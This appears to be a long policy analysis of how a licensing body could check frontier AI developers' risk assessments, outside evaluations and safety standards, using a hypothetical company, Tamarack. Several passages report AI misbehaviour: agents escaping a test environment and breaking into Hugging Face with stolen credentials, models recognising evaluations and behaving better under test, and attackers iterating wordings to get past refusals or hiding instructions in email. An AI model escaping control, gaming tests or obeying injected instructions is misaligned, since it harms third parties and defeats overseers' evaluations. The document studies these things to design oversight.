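This is a control argument, in which the applicant accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an inability argument (the model lacks the dangerous capability) and an alignment argument (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Inability is probably the easiest to test, but applicants will no longer be able to argue it as models improve.

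Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much longer argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, a section on limitations and a review by Claude. One main claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". In the four claims supporting it, Anthropic says only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If Claude often recognised when Anthropic was testing it, for example, more than one of the four could be wrong at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations.

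### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must do something, such as add safeguards or stop. An example was the limit of 5 percentage points on uplift in Tamarack's draft licence. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, such as one extra biological attack in 1,000 years.

A model's risk can change while its capabilities stay the same. Tamarack's safeguards cut its risk by a factor of ten without changing what the model could do with them switched off. The risk could also rise without any change to the model, for instance if laboratory equipment became cheaper or more people wanted to carry out attacks.

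Tamarack can check a capability threshold with a test. To check a risk threshold, it also has to know how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, and there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks. Somebody must also decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for the model's benefits, which is a moral and political question, and it is far from obvious that Tamarack's executives should answer it.

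Companies have mostly avoided saying how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's threshold for misuse is "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other harm would count under xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept.

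Instead, companies pair capability thresholds with safeguards, so a model that reaches a certain level of ability must have a matching level of protection. This is a sensible way to avoid estimating the risk of every model separately, but someone still has to show that the protection is strong enough for the ability. Nine of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied made almost no visible attempt to show this.

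### How good the companies' documents are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the frontier safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks are general policies for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks, while a licence applicant would have to apply such a policy to a particular model. They are still a good guide to what companies are willing to commit to in writing.

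The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One person first scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two more people checked all the scores.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
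|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion. A typical company could nearly triple its score by doing this. The 28 per cent for analysis looks too low, though. Other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that dimension, so the combined score should be higher than OpenAI's.

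Analysis is still the weakest area, and the one a licensing body would need most. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass refusals that succeed. Eight companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other four scored 10 per cent.

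The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The study also scored companies' documents rather than their practices, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly, and one with a precise but far too lenient threshold could do well. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

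Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both removed specific promises without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain unredacted documents. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework in August omitted them.

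Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, then dropped both the figure and the dates. It also began to allow itself to compare risks with competitors' when deciding whether to release a model. The companies' practices may not have changed, and two companies are too few to establish a trend across the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published extensive reasons, which outsiders can at least dispute.

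### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic goes further than most developers by publishing risk reports on its models and letting outsiders review them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6 to argue there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

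METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A licensing official in that position could reasonably approve the model but should still send the report back.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company meets this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

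In the version it kept confidential, Anthropic was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

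METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It still agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both findings can hold because models cross a good early-warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

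METR published its own estimate the same day, finding that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. A numerical threshold can be hard to apply when plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought after reading METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

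Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is a fair concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk METR was studying. But the redaction also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it was necessary. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress should subpoena the full report.

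### What a licensing body could do with the document

To check Tamarack's assessment, a licensing body could start by requiring every applicant to use the same format. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks they identified in each model, their analysis and their safeguards before they put the model on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offers developers a template, based mainly on the code, for the policy behind such reports. With a common format, an official would notice straight away if Tamarack left the box for probability empty. The form should also have room for hazards that its designers did not think of.

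The body could also demand the underlying evidence, including raw test results and survey answers. That would give it a chance to find errors like the missing answer that became a "no". It could also see when a striking figure measured the wrong thing. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR put the company's overall speed-up at about twofold. Officials could read commercial secrets in confidence, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for redacting them, though the agency would need very good security.

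An outside review takes more work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of research acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's time for one hazard at one company. Reviewing five hazards in the same depth for each of 20 models a year would take more than 50 people working full-time. An agency could save effort by reusing evidence between similar models and examining only the weakest claims closely.

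It should also choose the reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. But none of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study had promised not to interfere with outside findings.

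Finally, the body could punish false statements. The defence contractors who vouched for their own cybersecurity are a good reason to give it this power, but it would not catch every misleading statement. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" left out the company's own doubts, but it matched the central estimate, so it was probably not false. A better rule would require applicants to state the range as well as the central estimate, and forbid them to sound more certain in public than in the confidential file. The body should not penalise companies for admitting problems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet about, and a developer that expected a fine for each mistake would disclose fewer.

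### Are the numbers just guesswork?

A sceptic could say that Tamarack's estimate of 0.01 attacks a year is only a guess. Suppose its figures for the number of would-be attackers, the share who get past the safeguards, and the help they receive could each be three times too high or too low. If all three errors went the same way, the true figure could be 27 times higher or lower, which is anywhere from about one attack every four years to one every 2,700. A company that wanted a licence could choose its inputs to get almost any answer in that range.

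Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it finds the remaining risk acceptable. But unless the limit is written down, outsiders can't see how much risk the company accepts or notice when that changes. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a tolerance can start as a description of an outcome the company must prevent, although they want companies to add probabilities.

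Writing out the estimate also shows the agency what to investigate. No experiment can count future terrorists, but Tamarack can test its safeguards and measure how much the model helps. If good tests settled those two inputs, the range would narrow to between one attack every 33 years and one every 300. That range is still wide, but even its lowest rate would exceed a limit of one attack in 1,000 years.

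The sceptic is right that such estimates should not decide an application by themselves, because they are too easy to manipulate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, which is one possible reason even the best companies scored so poorly on risk analysis. For now, the best approach seems to be the one Schuett and colleagues recommended to NIST, which sets firm limits on test results and uses an overall risk estimate as a check. If Tamarack passed every test but its own estimate exceeded the agency's limit, the agency should withhold the licence until Tamarack had explained the difference or reduced the risk.

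## External evaluation: who tests, with what access, and what a test can show

Some claims in Tamarack's risk assessment need testing, such as how often the model refuses to help with a weapon. Tamarack will have run its own tests, but it wants the licence, so the agency would also want results from testers who gain nothing if the model passes.

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, outsiders can repeat a developer's tests or examine the same claim by a different method. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, but this is less useful to a licensing body, because someone who fills a gap in Tamarack's team is helping with the work rather than checking it.

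### Kinds of check and the access they need

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assessment" loosely for very different jobs. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms let companies do something that looks rigorous but ignores the real risks. A licence would need to say which of these checks it required:

| Check | What it asks | Access the assessor needs |
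|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What could the model do if nothing held it back? | A version with its refusals switched off, plenty of computing power, and permission to fine-tune the model and connect it to tools |
| Red-teaming | How could a determined person make the model fail or cause harm? | At least the public version, with an account that Tamarack will not close for misuse |
| Test of safeguards | How often do refusals, monitoring and account closures stop misuse? | The complete service as customers will get it, plus the monitoring records |
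| Audit of conduct | Does the company do what it promised? | Internal records and private interviews with staff |

Some problems are hard to find by testing any version of the model. If Tamarack had trained its model to refuse the 200 questions on a well-known test, the model would do very well on that test but might still answer a similar question that isn't on it. An assessor with the training records could spot this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, made a related point in comments to a Californian working group, citing *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Stephen Casper and colleagues (CDT, 2025). The paper argues that assessors need information about training and deployment. Black-box access only lets an assessor send requests and read the answers.

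But wide access is risky, because the version without safeguards is the most dangerous one and each outside organisation that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Assessors could work on Tamarack's own computers instead, but then Tamarack could see which tests they ran and prepare for them next time.

Assessors should also disclose their methods and the version they tested, as Bogen (2025) recommends in *Assessing AI*. Otherwise Tamarack could change the model a week later and keep quoting the report.

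### Who tests frontier models now

CAISI is the main government tester in the United States and has agreements with five developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

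CAISI's earlier testing with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

But it is hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests are. The May announcement gives the number of evaluations but not the results or the names of the models. CAISI has published more about Chinese models that anyone can download, including a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's. The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

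A government tester that relies on voluntary agreements can also lose its access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A licensing law would solve this problem for its own testers, because a developer that denied them access could not get a licence.

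The best-known private assessor is METR, which grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. It now also investigates incidents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August.

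More companies will soon have outside auditors of some kind. On 29 September, six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for independent assessment of their safety controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

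The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could therefore be hired a month before there are any standards to check, and each company will write its own. The companies set no date for finishing the audits.

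### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers put 300 dangerous questions to Tamarack's model and it refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have missed its failures by chance.

If the model fails on a share *p* of such questions, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

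If customers send the model 10 million requests a day, and the test questions are typical of those requests, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the real number of failures could be much lower. But 300 trials are too few to find rare failures. If the model failed once in 10,000 requests, it would fail 1,000 times a day, and a test of 300 requests would still show no failures 97 per cent of the time.

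The figures look better if only dangerous requests count. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, or 100 a day. After 300 trials of such requests without a failure, the upper bound is one failure a day. After 3 million, it is one failure every 27 years. Testers therefore learn far more from trials that concentrate on dangerous requests.

But three million realistic questions about weapons would be very hard to produce. If an expert needed one minute to check each answer, checking alone would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of one person's working time. Software could write the questions and check the answers much faster, but someone would have to show that the software was reliable.

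A licensing body could turn this into a pass mark by requiring an upper bound below 1 per cent. Tamarack would then need about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one. The licensing body would have to require new questions after any failure, because if Tamarack could fix the one bad answer and run the same 300 questions again, the second result would prove very little.

### Attackers and new uses

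The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent random draw from the requests the model will receive in use. If software produces 3 million questions by rewording 300, the model may pass all versions of a question or fail them all, so the test could provide little more evidence than 300 trials.

Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in 100 million gets past the refusals. Three million random trials would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who adjusts the wording after each refusal, and keeps whatever seems to work, might find it in an afternoon and post it online. The failure rate among people who want to misuse the model could jump from almost zero to almost 100 per cent without any change to the model.

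For safeguards against attackers, a better measure is the effort needed to defeat them. Safes are already rated this way. A US rating of TL-30 means specialists with tools failed to break into the safe in 30 minutes of working time. A licence could require that skilled testers spend 1,000 hours on the model without finding a general way around its refusals. This would show the agency roughly how much work an attacker faces, though it would not give a failure rate. The agency could require more hours for models that could do more harm.

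Uses also change after the test. Tamarack might connect its model to customers' email accounts, where a stranger's message could contain hidden instructions to the model. Tests of the website would give almost no information about that danger. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the difficulty of predicting how people will use or misuse a system as one reason that assessment is still an open problem. Testers can't sample uses that nobody has thought of yet, which is a strong argument for the repeated testing in *Certified Safe*.

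### Why a test can miss what a model can do

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. If Tamarack's model breaks into a test server, the testers know it can. If it fails, they may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. If the model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten, testers who let it try five times will see no success 59 per cent of the time. A criminal who lets it try 100 times will almost certainly succeed. An agency could therefore require many attempts at each task and ask for proof that the testers tried hard to improve the model's performance. It could also set the pass mark below the level it fears, to leave room for abilities the testers did not find.

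External evaluations can take longer than companies want. Carvao quotes Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, as wanting government reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, but it involved interviewing staff and studying internal data, and a tester with a ready-made set of problems can finish much sooner. A few weeks may be enough to run existing tests, especially if the agency has been practising on copies of the model saved during training, but is unlikely to be enough to test for a new kind of danger.

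Rushed testing can also be dangerous in itself. According to a *New York Times* report on company emails, cited by Duball, OpenAI executives called for faster testing and the work went ahead without adequate security checks, months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could badly weaken the evidence from clean trials. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Suppose Tamarack's model recognised 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 would show how it behaves with real customers, so the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The testers might not know which 30 those were.

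More realistic tests and records of how the model has behaved in use should help. An assessor could also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test, although that reasoning may be incomplete. Assessors can do none of this through the public interface alone, so the need for deeper access will probably grow as models get better at recognising tests.

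### The warning from the Boeing 737 MAX

A good test is little use if the people who run it are afraid to report the result. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees checked much of the 737 MAX against the FAA's rules, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

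The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee later found that some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but that Boeing had not told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

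Delegation had worked well in aviation for decades, and a company's engineers usually know its aircraft best. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each employee who does the delegated work, and prohibited managers from interfering with that work.

An AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate, because many of the people who can test a frontier model already work for its developer. Tamarack's staff could reasonably run the routine tests while outsiders repeated a sample of them. But the agency should not let Tamarack's employees sign off on the tests for weapons or hacking, where one hidden result could be disastrous.

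### Who picks and pays the assessor

An outside firm can face the same pressure as an employee if the developer chooses and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the company or by vendors it selects. This is slightly overstated, since CAISI also tests models, but CAISI publishes so little that the public mostly depends on the companies and the assessors they choose.

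Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design Tamarack's safety controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is fair. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues for rules on independence by citing Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it.

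Evaluators have begun to write such rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while one of its staff was negotiating a job at the company under review. He also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

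Drafters could close most of these gaps with a few more sentences. For example, a licence could bar assessors from working for a developer for two years before and after testing its models. Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to address is that an assessor may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Disclosure does not help, because every assessor who relies on voluntary access has this motive.

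Some organisations are less exposed to it. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research says the group depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". But an assessor with no official relationship usually has less access. Bogen describes this trade-off between access and credibility as common to every approach.

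A licensing body could break the link by choosing the assessor itself. Tamarack would pay the body a fee, and the body would assign an approved assessor and guarantee it access. Tamarack could object to an assessor that was a competitor, but could not choose its own. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would serve much the same purpose by providing both accreditation and funding. Government testers' independence would still need some protection. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and an agency that both helps companies and tests their models may find it hard to give them bad news.

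Accreditation would let the agency exclude assessors who lack the necessary skill or independence. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls, but neither group is automatically qualified to do everything. The agency could therefore accredit them separately for each kind of check. It should start with modest requirements, since very strict ones might leave only two or three eligible firms and a long queue. The European Union is working on the same problem, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that its AI Office held on it.

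Liability could also keep assessors honest, but the right level is hard to set. An assessor might earn $500,000 for testing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage after missing a flaw, few firms would take the work, and those that did would write reports too hedged to be useful. If it could never be sued, it would have less reason to be careful. A sensible compromise would make assessors liable, up to a limit, for false statements and gross negligence.

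Assessors need protection as well. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says that outside AI testers lack the legal protections and reporting channels that software security researchers have. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in Tamarack's public service might keep quiet for fear that Tamarack would close their account or sue. A licence could require Tamarack to accept reports of flaws and not to punish people who test in good faith.

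### When an audit requirement achieves little

In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about the law and found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It may have missed some, but 20 is a tiny number for a city that size. The institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer.

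CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change what employers did. CDT lists eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective, and warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Companies can also ignore an audit, or use even a good one for their own purposes, as *Outsider Oversight* found in the market for AI hiring tools. A licence would at least make the audit hard to skip, since Tamarack could not release its model without one. But Tamarack could still advertise a pass on a narrow assessment as proof that the whole model was safe. The agency could reduce that risk by publishing a short summary of every assessment, including what the assessor did not examine.

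### Talking to the assessor

An audit of conduct also depends on what employees feel free to say. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described this as a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

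The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

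OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what staff send to an assessor, especially if the material would help competitors or hackers. But the researchers feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right about that, METR or any later assessor could learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

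A licence could make such disputes less likely by settling the rules before the assessor arrives. Tamarack's employees would have a legal right to answer the assessor's questions without a manager present, and the assessor would have a duty to keep trade secrets confidential. Tamarack could ask the agency to restrict access to a particular document, such as one that explained how to break into its servers, but could not impose the restriction on its own. Before dismissing someone over contact with the assessor, Tamarack would have to show the agency which rule that person had broken.

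## Who drafts the safety standards

Tamarack's assessor needs a standard to test against, and whoever writes that standard can decide the result in advance. In Tamarack's hypothetical trial on biological weapons, the top of the confidence interval for uplift was about 13 percentage points. Tamarack fails if the drafters set the limit at 5 points and passes if they set it at 15.

There are five main candidates for the job:

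| Drafter | Who decides | Speed so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST, after consulting the public | About two years for the AI RMF | Can't make anyone comply |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, by vote | Usually about three years | Needs broad agreement |
| A regulator | Officials, after public comment | Nearly five years for the Pentagon's CMMC rule | Slow, and short of experts |
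| Developers | Each company for itself | Months or less | Can weaken their own rules |
| Authorised private bodies | Each body, within goals the government sets | Mostly untried | May depend on the companies they check |

### How each drafter works

NIST publishes drafts, reads the comments and then decides on the final text. Nobody outside the agency has a vote, so no single company can block a document. But NIST answers to the president, who can order changes, as in the 2025 instruction to revise the AI RMF.

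The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Most drafters are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies.

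Consensus works well for technical specifications such as the size of a screw thread, but Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that it suits AI standards badly because many of the choices are about values. Their example is an ISO/IEC document on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures of unfairness. Outside AI standards, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they are accountable to the public in a way that a committee of engineers is not.

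A regulator would normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to the important ones and issue a final rule that binds everyone, though companies could challenge it in court. US agencies generally have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. For a rule on biological weapons, the benefit depends on the chance of an attack, which is very hard to estimate.

Developers can write and undo standards faster than anyone else, since they know their models and need nobody's agreement. xAI, for example, dropped the hacking thresholds that its own model had exceeded. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers agree on common practices. This could stop one company from quietly falling behind the others on safety, but the public has no vote in the Forum or in the standards a developer writes alone.

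### The preference for consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 would limit a US licensing agency's choice among these drafters. It requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply the act in Circular A-119.

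Under OMB (2016), a consensus standards body must be open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, and fair in how it handles objections. It must also offer appeals and seek general agreement, though not unanimity. A group made up only of AI developers would probably fail the balance requirement.

The exception is wide because "impractical" includes cases where a standard would be inadequate or would not serve the agency's regulatory needs. An agency that uses a government standard instead has to explain why in a report.

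This would complicate a licence based on the AI RMF. NIST consulted widely but wrote the framework itself, so the framework probably does not count as a consensus standard, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, probably does. Tamarack could argue that the agency should accept its ISO certificate alone. The agency could reasonably reply that the ISO standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Congress could also settle the matter by telling the agency in the licensing law to write its own standards.

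An agency can incorporate its chosen standard into a regulation by reference, which means naming the document and edition instead of copying the text. The standard then binds companies as if the agency had printed it in full. This saves a lot of drafting, but the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a new edition, so the regulation can end up requiring an outdated one, as happened with CMMC.

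Access is also a problem because ISO sells its standards, so if the law incorporates them, people may have to pay to read it. OMB tells agencies to consider a standard's price and whether its publisher will let people read it online for free, at least during the comment period. Free access seems like a reasonable minimum for a licence meant to protect the public.

### Private regulators

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, want to separate the goals of regulation from the methods. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would choose an outcome, license several private regulators that could achieve it, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Any that lowered their standards to win customers could lose their licences.

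For biological weapons, the government might ask for high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors make certain toxins. One private regulator might hire 30 biologists to attack Tamarack's model, while another might build software that searches for ways around its refusals. Tamarack would pick whichever was cheaper or quicker. A government panel of experts would keep checking that both methods were good enough.

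The attraction of private standard-setting is that organizations could make money by inventing better tests. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentives or support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea and proposes that private bodies develop most of the technical standards and evaluations.

The scheme suits self-driving cars better than frontier models. If cars under one private regulator crash twice as often as the rest, the government can see it and act. But there may be no AI-assisted biological attack for years, however well or badly the private regulators do their job. The panel would have to judge their methods instead of their results, so the government would still need much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

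Competition may also be weak. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a healthy market of regulators, and they cite the credit-rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, were shielded from liability for mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark would add government oversight, but say their model cannot make up for a government unwilling to regulate.

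California has passed a much milder version, SB 813, after several changes to who would write the standards. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, described independent panels of experts and academics that would write them. In a later version, "independent verification organisations" would certify models against requirements they set themselves, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Another version, analysed by the California Assembly, included a state commission and an "advanced safety standard".

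The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, has no commission. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), organisations that want the state's designation will propose their own benchmarks and methods. A state agency must set the criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028. To help identify standards, it must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

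The law lets developers pay the organisations that assess them, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Even an assessor that takes no fee may need the developer's help. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A small organisation would struggle to find that much money for each case, though the credits do not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

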